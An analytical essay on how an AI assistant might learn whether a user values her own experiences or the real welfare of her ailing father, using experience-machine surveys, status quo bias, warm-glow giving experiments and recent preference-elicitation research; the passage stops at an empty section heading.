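> This is an imagined case. Next month a fault in the care records will make my letters wrong, and nobody will ever discover it. You have to choose between two versions of the month. In version A, your father is well on 20 days out of 30, but my letters say 28 and you believe them. In version B, he is well on 28 days, but my letters say 20 and you believe them. You can't change your choice, you will forget making it, and your father will never hear of it. Nothing you do during the month will affect his health. Both versions cost the same, and after the month everything will be the same in both. Which would you choose?

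The experience hypothesis predicts A, and the outcome hypothesis predicts B. Both versions mislead Ana by eight days, so a dislike of being misled does not favour either option. The scenario blames a fault in the records so that her opinion of dishonest assistants does not affect her choice. She has to forget the choice, or she would not believe the letters, and it has to be final, or she might pick A and plan to check on him later.

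On the mixed hypothesis, if every day counts equally, she picks A only if a is above 0.5. If the letters gave a count of 25 days in A and 23 in B, the count would be off by five days in both, but the threshold would be 0.8. If the letters were identical and only her father's condition differed, she would lose nothing by choosing B and would choose it if she gave his condition any weight, so her answer would show only that a is less than 1.

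However the question is worded, it still involves her father, so Ana might choose B because she owes it to him, even if his health adds nothing to how good the month is for her by her own standards. The assistant could ask a second question in which nobody else has a stake. Suppose she once planted a cherry tree on land that nobody visits. Would she rather it were alive and she thought it dead, or dead and she thought it alive? If she prefers the living tree, her duty to her father can't be the reason.

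The assistant can point out that A and B differ in two ways, but it should not tell Ana to think about only one of them, because it needs to learn how she weighs one against the other. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested advice to concentrate on one feature with 12 people who compared ways for a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Some questions came with a sentence naming the feature that earlier teaching had neglected, such as the distance to a person. With this sentence, the system learned the intended reward better, and people found the questions easier to answer. But one participant was unsure how much priority to give that feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features independently. In simulations with one neglected feature, the advice helped at first but later made results worse, because the answers contained no information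 about how to weigh that feature against the rest.

### Asking for a standing instruction

The assistant could instead ask Ana for a general rule, for example whether it should always tell her bad news about her father. If it asks her at the start, the question doesn't suggest that anything has happened to him. If it asks later whether she would want to hear about a fall, she may conclude that he has fallen. She also has a reason to think carefully about the rule, because she knows the assistant will act on it.

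However, asking about this particular rule does little to show which hypothesis is true. Suppose her father is well nine weeks in ten, and her comfort, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals her confidence that he is well. If the assistant always tells her the truth, her comfort is 1 in nine weeks out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9. If it always sends good news, she learns nothing from the letters, so she is 90 per cent confident every week and the average is again 0.9. On the experience hypothesis, her answer therefore depends on whether she finds constant doubt or the occasional terrible week harder to bear. On the outcome hypothesis, she wants bad news if she can do something about it and is otherwise indifferent. A "yes" is compatible with both hypotheses, but a "no" is some evidence for the experience hypothesis, at least if the news would have let her help.

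The assistant would learn more by asking about a general rule than about a single choice between brighter reports and an unreported nurse's visit. It could ask, "If I can improve your father's care in ways my letters will never mention, should I spend money on that before I spend it on things you would notice?" The outcome hypothesis predicts yes and the experience hypothesis predicts no.

Any general rule also has to cover cases Ana did not have in mind, since "bad news" could mean a missed lunch or a stroke. She may say "always tell me" because she doesn't trust the assistant to decide what is minor, a reason that has more to do with the assistant than with her father. It would be sensible to ask for the rule and then describe two or three cases it covers, so that Ana can revise it if she dislikes what it implies.

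If she asks the assistant not to tell her about the missed lunches, her request also gives it permission to leave them out, even if it doesn't know why she wants this. But the assistant can't infer from that request that she would accept a false report of a stroke.

### Language models that ask about preferences

Developers are now training language models to choose their own questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for image generation. The researchers removed some details from descriptions of images and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. A second language model had the full description and played the user, answering only what the assistant asked. The assistant earned reward according to how many of the missing details it recovered, so it learned to ask about the details that mattered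 most. In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to reproduce reference images over 456 sessions. They got closer to the images and answered fewer questions when they used the trained assistant.

The researchers chose images partly because people can inspect the result, but that also means the study can't separate experience from outcome. If a user wanted a picture of a red car, she can see whether the car is red, and no hidden fact about the picture could matter to her.

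Another approach predicts a person's preferences from what is known about other people's. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns which preferences tend to go together, asks a new user up to five questions and predicts the rest. Its questions resemble requests for standing instructions, because the user states a general preference, such as how much detail she wants, rather than choosing between described cases. With simulated users, the system's answers matched their preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a system trained by reinforcement learning. A similar system might predict Ana's attitude to her father's care from her attitude to the cherry tree, if such attitudes go together across people. But Bose and colleagues studied preferences about the style of an answer. Like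 Pranav M R and colleagues and Merker and colleagues, they did not test whether people value experiences or outcomes.

Good questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it made a recommendation. These people spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 60 per cent of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46 per cent. They may have been right to accept some of the extra recommendations, which took their answers into account. But they also accepted 52 per cent of the recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39 per cent for the others. They were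 more likely to accept such a mistake when it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

Ana may likewise check her father's reports less closely after a careful conversation about how much he matters to her. When the assistant asks such questions, it could also give her the phone number of a neighbour or carer, so that she can check on him without relying on its letters.

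## How far answers about unfamiliar situations can be trusted

In surveys of hundreds of people, between 10 and 87 per cent said they would choose Nozick's experience machine, depending on how the question described the choice. Researchers have studied this question more than any other that separates people who value experiences from people who value outcomes, so the surveys are a good guide to how far an assistant could rely on what Ana says about situations she has never been in.

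Nozick published the thought experiment in 1974 and revised it in 1989. In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, you enter for the rest of your life and forget having done so. Everyone else may enter too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The argument is short:

1. Most people decline to plug in.
2. They decline because they value something besides their own experiences.
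3. So experience is not all they value.

Philosophers usually then conclude that experience is not all that is good for people, which would refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. That conclusion needs further support, because most people also value wealth and it doesn't follow that everyone should. An assistant trying to learn what Ana values doesn't need that conclusion. If the three steps held for her, they would rule out the experience hypothesis.

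In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality, which supports the claim that most people decline. Why they chose it is less clear. Weijers also asked for their reasons, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused disregarded a condition of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Another 10 per cent seemed to add frightening details. Some said they had responsibilities to others. Another 9 per cent objected that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version requires, would be depressing, which is a good reason to refuse for someone who cares only about experience.

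If we discard the 44 per cent of refusals that seem to rest on a misreading, about 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so about three-quarters of the remaining students still prefer reality. This correction is one-sided, since some of the 13 may have misread the scenario too. Weijers also grants that the reasons people write down may not be the ones that led to their choice.

### Turning the offer round

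In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine question by asking undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in one all along, because the operators had connected the wrong person. *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the choice he gave them, which was to stay, with no memory of the conversation, or to "go back to your real life". The description of real life varied, and about 24 students received each version. When real life was a cell in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. When students were told only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent did.

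The Monaco result is the strangest because the experience and outcome hypotheses both predict that these students would leave the machine, yet half of them stayed. Leaving would give them contact with reality and presumably a more enjoyable life. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are regardless of the merits of the alternatives. On this account, people stay inside or outside the machine because switching would mean giving up the life they know. He maintains this view in a recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), and adds risk aversion as a further influence.

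Studies of more ordinary choices provide good evidence of the bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes one in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other at no cost. Only about 10 per cent did, although about half should have received the one they liked less. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with an expensive, reliable supply preferred what they had, as did 58 per cent of those with a cheap, unreliable one. Only 6 per cent of each group wanted the other group's supply.

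It is harder to say how much of De Brigard's result comes from this bias. The 50 per cent figure comes from 24 people, so it is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. The philosopher Basil Smith raised a more basic objection in 2011. Students who leave the machine lose everyone they have ever known, and wanting to keep those people is not obviously a mistake. *A response to experience machine* says the reversed scenario removes the worry about abandoning one's family, but on Smith's view people would now abandon their family by leaving the machine instead of by entering it. Smith ran his own version with a more varied group in two countries, stressing that those who left would have to start life anew, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

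If people favour what they have, Nozick's version of the question overstates how many people prefer reality, and De Brigard's reversed version overstates how many prefer the machine.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to write a version that favours neither side. A stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. Respondents say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and on society. Of the students who answered, 54.5 per cent recommended the machine. (Weijers's notes give 77 respondents. Some later accounts give 82, but no whole number of people out of 82 makes 54.5 per cent.)

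That is about 40 points more than accepted Nozick's offer. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019), a set of slides for a later talk, divides the difference into three steps. Removing irrelevant details from the scenario added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and making the status quo neutral added another 12. An earlier trial in 2011 found a similar effect for the last step. In that trial, 60 per cent of 124 students recommended the machine when the status quo was neutral, and 48 per cent of 93 did when it was not. So status quo bias seems real but smaller than De Brigard's contrast suggests, even if choosing for a stranger raises acceptance partly by reducing that bias. Weijers concluded that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters to well-being.

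A person's answer about what someone else should do may not show what they value for themselves. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. They may be thinking more clearly about the stranger or just applying a different standard. Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the scenario. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had misread or embellished the scenario.

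In a later online survey, Weijers asked 140 American adults whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them, and 42 per cent said yes. Another 101 read the same scenario with the addition that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent said yes. Weijers takes this to show that reality matters less to people than their relationships do. But anyone who stays outside in the second scenario will be lonely, so the experience hypothesis also predicts that more people will enter. The comparison therefore can't show whether people want real friends or the experience of having them.

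*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), the first of these surveys, also suggests that answers vary with how someone's life is going. People were more likely to choose the machine if they had felt depressed in the past week or were interested in virtual reality. Weijers tested many traits and had not yet corrected for testing so many, so some of these links may be due to chance. Still, an assistant that asked Ana in a bad month might get a different answer than in a good month.

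### When both lives are equally pleasant

Nozick's offer, De Brigard's prison version and Weijers's surveys all make the machine more enjoyable than the alternative, so a person who chooses it may value reality but value the extra pleasure more. Cosker-Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that many people are like this, and De Brigard's figures support the point. When De Brigard asked students whether they would leave the machine, 87 per cent chose to stay if the alternative was prison, but only 50 per cent if it was Monaco. Status quo bias alone would not produce that difference, because both groups were considering leaving the same machine.

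Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and Boris would die if he chose neither. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no option for saying that the choice made no difference, which is the answer a convinced hedonist would give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Cosker-Rowland replies that people also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, they should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

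Another objection, known as the freebie problem, is harder to answer. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only experience matters will still choose reality when both lives are equally pleasant, because she loses nothing by it and gains something if she is wrong. The same problem affects a question in which Ana's letters are identical and only her father's condition differs. If she picks the month in which he is well, she may be convinced that his condition matters to her, or she may be choosing it just in case it does.

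| What people considered | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer | 79 students | 16% |
| already inside, real life in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| already inside, real life rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| for Boris, machine more enjoyable | 77 students | 55% |
| for oneself, machine more enjoyable | 140 adults | 42% |
| the same, with family and friends gone | 101 adults | 68% |
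| for Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 adults | 10% |

The mixed hypothesis can account for much of this variation, because it says a person's choice depends on how much more enjoyable the machine is as well as on her a. Everyone whose a is below 1 declines if both lives are equally pleasant, but even people with a fairly small a will enter if the machine is far more enjoyable. So 10 per cent and 55 per cent could both be right about the same population, if most people in it give reality some weight and about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. The assistant can't infer Ana's a from any of these figures. It can't rely on them for a starting guess either, because it could get almost any number by choosing which survey to use.

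### What a refusal is worth

Suppose the assistant describes an imaginary clinic to Ana. Every Sunday it would give her the completely convincing experience of an afternoon with her father in good health. The fee would come out of the money for his care, and she would forget having signed up. Suppose also that she would accept with probability 0.9 if the experience hypothesis is true and 0.2 if the outcome hypothesis is true. These are the same figures as for the choice between brighter reports and the nurse, so starting from even odds, the expected information gain is again 0.40 bits.

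Now suppose that half of all people refuse any strange offer, whatever they value. De Brigard's Monaco result makes this conceivable but hardly proves it. Ana's chance of accepting is then 0.45 on the experience hypothesis and 0.10 on the outcome hypothesis. Her chance of refusing is 0.55 on the experience hypothesis and 0.90 on the outcome hypothesis, so a refusal favours the outcome hypothesis by only about 1.6 to 1.

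| | Assistant unaware of the bias | Assistant that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| outcome hypothesis after a refusal | 89% | 62% |
| experience hypothesis after an acceptance | 82% | 82% |
| expected information gain | 0.40 bits | 0.12 bits |

An acceptance is as strong as before because nobody accepts out of dislike for strange offers. It just happens half as often.

Asking about more strange offers does not help much if the bias is a lasting trait of Ana's. If she refuses ten in a row, an assistant unaware of the bias multiplies the odds by eight each time and reaches odds of more than a billion to one in favour of the outcome hypothesis. The correct probability is 53 per cent, which is lower than after a single refusal. Even someone who cares about outcomes would probably accept one or two offers in ten, so ten straight refusals are mostly evidence that Ana refuses strange offers.

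The bias against change doesn't always favour the outcome hypothesis, because its effect depends on what Ana is used to. If the assistant has been sending her unusually cheerful letters for years and asks whether it should make them plainer and spend the time saved on her father, the bias would push her towards keeping the cheerful letters. Her answer would then seem to support the experience hypothesis, and an assistant that didn't notice the bias might neglect her father as a result.

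### Saying and doing

People may also choose differently when an offer is real. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias, and the best-known example is that people say in surveys that they would pay more for something than they actually do. In *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* (2012), Smith argues that this bias invalidates surveys about the experience machine, because someone who really learned that her whole life had been a simulation would be confused, incredulous and afraid, while a student filling in a form would not. He adds that people answer such surveys as the people they would like to be.

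Weijers replied in *We Can Test the Experience Machine* (2012) that calm answers may be more useful. Fear and confusion would probably make real choices less rational, and Nozick and De Brigard wanted to know what people value, which is closer to what people think they *should* choose. He added that an answer can be informative even when the person is not in the relevant state of mind. For example, people could predict fairly accurately, without feeling any fear, whether they would attempt a dangerous balancing stunt for a million dollars.

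Both are partly right about Ana. The assistant is looking for what is good by her own standards, so it has no reason to prefer the answer she would give in a panic. But her ideal self is a devoted daughter, who would refuse the clinic out of duty even if the experience hypothesis were true, and asking what she *should* choose encourages that answer. The assistant could instead ask which arrangement would be better for her, as Weijers's surveys do, though people don't always distinguish that from what is right.

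Ana may also be wrong about her own feelings. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how strongly, and for how long, an event will affect them. Suppose her true a is 0.4, but she expects a bad letter to upset her twice as much as it would. The harm to her experience then counts double when she compares it with her father's care, and she chooses like someone whose a is 0.57. An assistant that doesn't correct for this will shield her from bad news more than she would want if she predicted her feelings accurately.

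Ana may not have a settled view before the assistant asks. Weijers has asked people whether an event can make their lives go better or worse if they never feel its effects. He writes that they answer confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs that never affects them. If Ana is like this, the conversation partly creates the preference that the assistant is trying to measure. A contradiction between her answers would then be a sign that she is still making up her mind, and no reason to discard one of them as a mistake.

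### How the interface changes the answer

The way someone asks a question can change which option people say they prefer, even when those people know exactly what counts as good. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) showed this with a delivery game on a grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They taught players the scoring rules, then showed them pairs of short routes and asked which was better. Routes can be compared by the points collected along the way or by how good the decisions were, given everything the driver could have done. The paper calls the shortfall from the best decisions "regret". The two comparisons can differ, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

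The researchers tried to move players towards one standard or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each route's points or regret on the screen. With about 40 players in each group, the answers moved clearly towards whichever number was on display, although nobody had told the players to use it.
- They trained players to calculate one of the two numbers. With ten players in each group, this worked for both standards. When the players moved on to a different game, training in points still had an effect but training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired them out.
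- They changed only the question, with nine players in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards points, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect.

In a variant with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked which path players would prefer "to start with". They meant the phrase to draw attention to where each route would probably lead, but the only significant shift was towards regret. So even careful researchers can misjudge how a phrase will affect people's answers.

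The players' answers changed even though the rules of the game, and so the value of the routes, stayed the same. An assistant could unintentionally change Ana's answers in the same way. If it sums up each imagined month with a score for how reassuring the letters are, she may start choosing by that score, and the assistant will conclude that she cares about reassurance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check the players' answers against scoring rules they had written themselves, but nobody has a similar set of rules for what Ana values.

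Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Ana knows the assistant will act on what she says, so she may describe herself as the kind of daughter she wants it to work for. The researchers conclude that such answers are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable underlying preferences.

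### Checking for bias

Asking in both directions is a good start. After Ana has answered about the clinic, the assistant could ask whether she would stop going if she had been a client for years and had just found out. Someone who always keeps what she has will refuse to join and also refuse to stop. With the figures above, refusing to join and choosing to stop favours the outcome hypothesis by 64 to 1, while joining and then staying favours the experience hypothesis by about 20 to 1. The two questions together have an expected gain of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.19 for two offers to join something. More than half the time Ana will keep what she has in both cases, and the assistant will know that it has learned almost nothing.

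The calculation assumes that reversing the question changes only what Ana is used to. De Brigard's reversal changed more than that, and this one might too. If a daughter imagines discovering that she has been spending her father's care money on pleasant Sundays, she may want to stop out of guilt, whichever hypothesis is true.

The assistant could instead make an offer that is as strange as the Monaco case but good on both hypotheses. Suppose an unfamiliar organisation abroad could improve both her father's care and the truthful letters about him, at no cost and with no risk. If Ana still says no, the strangeness is probably what bothers her. Her answer is not evidence for either hypothesis, but it helps the assistant judge how much weight to give a refusal of the clinic. If this test identified the bias perfectly, the clinic question would yield 0.40 bits for half of all people and nothing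 for the rest, an average of 0.20 instead of 0.12.

Varying the wording of a question helps when the versions have different weaknesses. If Ana prefers her father's real welfare in a question about a machine, a question about a mix-up in the post and a question about a cherry tree, no single misreading is likely to explain all three answers. Three questions about machines would be much weaker evidence, because she could misread them all in the same way.

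To allow for bias in its calculation, an assistant has to estimate how large the bias is, and the surveys support anything from 12 points, for Weijers's last step, to the 50 per cent who turned down Monaco. If it assumes too much bias, it will give Ana's refusals too little weight and ask more questions than it needs to, while assuming too little will make it confident without good reason. Assuming too much is usually less harmful when her father's care depends on the answer.

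Making the question less strange may be better than correcting for its strangeness, but it can also change what the question tests. In 2018 the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share who chose the pleasant option rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel without giving them false perceptions of the world, so the new question no longer separates experience from outcome in the same way.

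Ana's choice between brighter reports and an extra nurse's visit is ordinary, but it still distinguishes valuing experiences from valuing outcomes. It also leaves her less to imagine. Weijers suggests that people fill in a scenario's missing details from their closest experience, so they imagine a flawless machine crashing because their computers crash. Ana has years of experience with letters and nurses, and most of it is relevant to her choice.

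A question about an ordinary situation can be as informative as one about a strange situation, even if it separates the two hypotheses less sharply. Suppose Ana would choose the reports with probability 0.75 under the experience hypothesis and 0.35 under the outcome hypothesis, because her choice also depends on practical doubts about nurses. Her answer would still provide 0.12 bits of information, as much as the clinic question does if half of all people refuse anything strange. The assistant can also carry out whichever option she picks.

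## Choices whose results the chooser will never learn

The assistant can also make Ana a real offer. Each month it sets aside 100 dollars of her money and asks her to divide it between brighter letters and a visitor who sits with her father in the afternoons and reads to him. The assistant tells Ana that it will never report on the visits or answer questions about them, and then it spends the money as she decided. Everything it tells her is true, and she spends real money however she divides it.

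The hidden benefit has to be one that doesn't affect the letters. The assistant writes truthfully about the father's health every week, so a nurse who made him healthier would also lead to better news in the letters, and Ana would have a reason to pay for the nurse even if she cared only about her own experience. Company in the afternoons works better, as long as the letters cover only his health, meals and medicine.

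When people write wills, they make choices whose results they may never learn. If Ana leaves money to her father in her will and dies before him, she will never learn how he fared. But making the will may give her peace of mind now, so she could be choosing it for that experience rather than for his welfare. The same difficulty arises with the visitor.

### Four versions of the offer

The assistant can vary whether Ana's payment improves her father's afternoons and whether it changes what she hears. That gives four offers:

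| | Ana's letters improve | Ana's letters stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Her father gets a visitor** | both hypotheses predict that she pays | only the outcome hypothesis predicts that she pays |
| **His afternoons stay the same** | only the experience hypothesis predicts that she pays | neither predicts that she pays |

Suppose the letters improve her experience by x and the visitor improves her father's life by y. Under the mixed hypothesis, the offers in the top row are worth a·x + (1−a)·y and (1−a)·y to her, and those in the bottom row are worth a·x and 0. The most she would pay for a visitor she reads about should therefore equal the most she would pay for a hidden visitor plus the most she would pay for better letters alone. If the two amounts differ, she cares about something the hypothesis leaves out.

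The offer that changes nothing measures how much people pay for other reasons, such as habit, politeness, confusion or the pleasure of giving. To set it up, the assistant could find a charity that has promised to fund the visitor anyway and will pay one dollar less for every dollar Ana pays. Her father then gets the same visits whatever she does.

The argument from a hidden-outcome choice to the outcome hypothesis is short:

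1. Ana pays for company for her father that she will never hear about.
2. Paying does not improve her experience.
3. Someone who cared only about her own experience would not pay for something that did not improve it.
4. So Ana gives some weight to how her father is.

Ana has to believe the terms, or she is not paying for what the assistant thinks she is. She also has to understand them, because a confused experience-seeker might pay by mistake. The weakest premise is that paying does not improve her experience. Choosing well may feel good at once, and she will go on believing that somebody is reading to her father. Under the experience hypothesis, her beliefs are part of her experience, so hiding the news does not by itself make the visitor worthless to her.

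### Helping someone and never hearing back

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s to find out whether people who feel empathy help for the other person's sake or for their own. They tried to create situations in which a helper could reach one of these goals without the other. In-Mind's *Altruism* gives the example of a student who seems interested in a course. If she is still interested after grades are given, a better grade was not her ultimate goal.

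In 1989, Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed that people who feel empathy help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy. If so, empathy should increase helping only when the helper expects to hear how things turned out. To test this, the researchers induced low or high empathy in participants, and told some that they would get feedback and others that they wouldn't. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, report that participants with high empathy helped more whether or not they expected feedback, which counts against the proposal.

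However, the experiment failed a check on whether it had worked as intended, so Smith and his co-authors set this result aside. They regrouped participants by how much more empathy than distress they reported. In this analysis, empathy made no difference to helping when there would be no feedback, as their proposal predicted. Batson and Shaw doubt that this difference in self-reports was a valid measure here. They think the experiment slightly favours altruism but place little confidence in it, which seems fair because the result depends on how one groups the participants.

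*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (Batson, Batson, Slingsby and colleagues, 1991) reports three experiments. In one, participants could help a young woman in need, but only some of them expected to hear whether she had improved. The results fitted altruism as the motive for helping better than a wish to share the joy of the person helped.

In the other two, participants could not help. They chose between hearing a second interview with a person in need and hearing an interview with someone else. Before choosing, they were told that experts put the chance of a substantial improvement by the second interview at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Someone looking for shared joy should be keener to listen as that chance rises. Participants with high empathy chose the person in need more often than those with low empathy did, but their interest did not rise steadily with the chance of improvement.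 There was weak evidence of such a rise among those with low empathy.

These last two experiments are weaker evidence about Ana than they seem. On the outcome hypothesis, news she cannot act on has no value to her, so wanting an update is not evidence that she cares about outcomes. An experience-seeker might want an update even when good news is unlikely, because not knowing is worse. The results mainly count against one kind of experience-seeking, the pursuit of happy endings. The experiment with the young woman is closer to Ana's offer, since those who helped without expecting feedback were acting for a result they would not hear about, though they could still enjoy thinking that they had helped.

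Batson's group also tested whether people take pleasure in the act of helping. In a 1988 experiment that Batson and Shaw describe, participants expected to be able to spare someone electric shocks without sacrifice or risk. Half then learned that, by chance, they would not get to help. Within each half, some also learned that the shocks had been called off. Participants with high empathy felt better when the threat was gone, whether or not they had removed it themselves. So their pleasure does not seem to have come from taking credit, though their relief fits both hypotheses.

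Another experiment in the series tested what helpers were thinking about. Participants named the colours of printed words while deciding whether to help a woman who was bringing up her brother and sister after their parents died. People are slower to name the colour of a word when its meaning is on their mind. Among participants with high empathy, helping was associated with slower responses to words about the woman's plight, such as LOSS and ADOPT, but not to PROUD or PRAISE. This is modest evidence that they were not helping in order to feel proud, though a reward can motivate a person who isn't thinking about it much.

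### Paying when the payment changes nothing

Economists call the pleasure of giving "warm glow" and have tried to measure it with money. Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, used an arrangement like the offer that changes nothing. Students at a university in Minnesota each picked one of ten charities, which would receive 10 dollars from the experimenters. Each student then got 10 dollars and could pass any part of it to the charity, but the experimenters would reduce their own gift by the same amount. The instructions said that the charity would receive "neither more nor less than $10". (In the last of the six sessions, both amounts were 15 dollars.)

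Of the 144 students who made decisions, 102 later showed that they had understood that their gifts would not add to what the charity received. Fifty-seven per cent of the 102 still gave something, and on average they gave about a fifth of their money. In comparable studies where the gifts did add to the total, people gave between 30 and 49 per cent.

That makes Ana's choice weaker evidence that she values outcomes. Her picking the unreported nurse's visit favoured the outcome hypothesis by 8 to 1, assuming she would pick it with probability 0.1 if she cared only about experience. If the pleasure of giving raised that probability to 0.57, the same choice would favour the outcome hypothesis by only 1.4 to 1, and the expected information gain would fall from 0.40 bits to less than 0.05. The figure of 0.57 is pessimistic, because a student who gave away a single dollar counts as a giver, whereas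 Ana would be giving up the whole improvement in her letters.

Some of the giving may also have had other causes. Keeping everything made sense for a student who felt no warm glow, so if such a student was confused, the only possible mistake was to give. When Crumpler and Grossman added a two-question quiz just before the decision, 51 per cent of those who understood gave, compared with 77 per cent in the earlier sessions. Every dollar a student gave also saved the experimenters a dollar, so some students may have given out of kindness to them. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) reruns the design alongside a treatment in which the experimenters are the recipients, to measure that kindness separately. Ana could likewise pay out of kindness to the charity that had promised to fund the visitor.

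Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, found a much weaker warm glow. They paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The student could give money for books, which the Red Cross would hand to the child. The only other donor of books to that child was a foundation whose contribution was fixed. Each student made six decisions with different budgets, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

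In one decision the student had 46 dollars and the foundation gave 4. In another the student had 40 and the foundation gave 10. The total is 50 both times, so someone who cares only about the child's books and her own spending money will give 6 dollars less in the second case and leave the child with the same number of books. Someone who enjoys giving will cut her gift by less. Economists call the reduction "crowd-out". The students cut their gifts by 97 cents for every dollar moved from them to the foundation, which is close to complete crowd-out. When the foundation gave 28 or 34 dollars instead of 4 or 10, they cut their gifts by only 82 cents per dollar.

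The difference between these two figures separates the motives. In the version published in 2017, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues explain that a single measurement of crowd-out fits many mixtures of altruism and warm glow, and can even fit warm glow alone. But as the child gets more books from elsewhere, each extra book matters less while the pleasure of giving stays the same, so warm glow has more influence on the last dollar given. In the 2014 paper, they estimate from the pattern across all six budgets that warm glow had less than a twentieth of the weight of altruism on average. About 9 per cent of the students seemed to give only for the warm glow, and the rest were divided about equally between altruists and people with both motives.

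The two experiments don't have to contradict each other. A child who has lost her home, and who will get no more books than the student provides, may arouse more concern than a large charity. Wording can matter as well. Crumpler and Grossman describe an earlier study in which people began with either 18 dollars for themselves and 2 for a charity, or 15 and 5. People who began with 15 and 5 gave 3 dollars less of their own money than the others when the experimenters called the charity's share a tax on the participant, but no less when the experimenters didn't mention a tax. An assistant that described part of Ana's usual bill as "your gift to your father" might change how much more she gave.

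### Using the same method with Ana

Suppose Ana spends L dollars on letters and C dollars on company, and each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Following the Pittsburgh model, let the value of each kind of spending be its logarithm. On the mixed hypothesis, she will choose L and C to maximise

a·ln(L) + (1−a)·ln(C).

The best division puts the fraction a of her money into letters, so if she divides 100 dollars equally, her a appears to be 0.5.

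But suppose that Ana cares only about her own experience, which includes the pleasure of giving. She maximises ln(L) + γ·ln(C), where γ is the strength of that pleasure. If γ is 1, she too divides the money equally, and the assistant wrongly concludes that half of what she wants is her father's good. If γ is 0.25, she spends 20 dollars on company, and the assistant still gets it wrong, estimating her a at 0.8 when it is 1.

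A second offer can distinguish these two Anas. The assistant tells Ana that a local fund already pays for 60 dollars' worth of visits and that anything she gives will be added to the fund's money. It then asks her to divide 100 dollars again.

| What Ana wants | Gives if there are no other visits | Gives if a fund pays for $60 of visits |
|---|---|---|
| good letters and company for her father, equally | $50 | $20 |
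| good letters and the pleasure of giving, equally | $50 | $50 |

If Ana gives because she cares about her father, she needs to add only 20 dollars to the fund's contribution to give him 80 dollars' worth of company, and she spends her other 80 dollars on letters. If she gives because she enjoys giving, she gets no enjoyment from the fund's contribution, so her gift doesn't change. Most people presumably fall between the two.

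The assistant also has to be careful about copying the Pittsburgh experiment's random choice of which decision to carry out. Say a visit costs 30 dollars and is worth 20 to Ana, and choosing it gives her pleasure worth 3. If the assistant always carries out her choice, she declines, because 23 is less than 30. If it carries out only one choice in ten, the expected cost is 3 dollars and the expected value of the visit is 2, but she still gets the whole pleasure of choosing, so she accepts. The assistant could test for this by seeing whether Ana becomes more generous as her choice becomes less likely to be carried out. If the Pittsburgh students felt a pleasure that did not shrink with the odds, the experiment exaggerated their warm glow, and altruism was even more important than the estimates suggest.

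### Pleasure in believing that he has company

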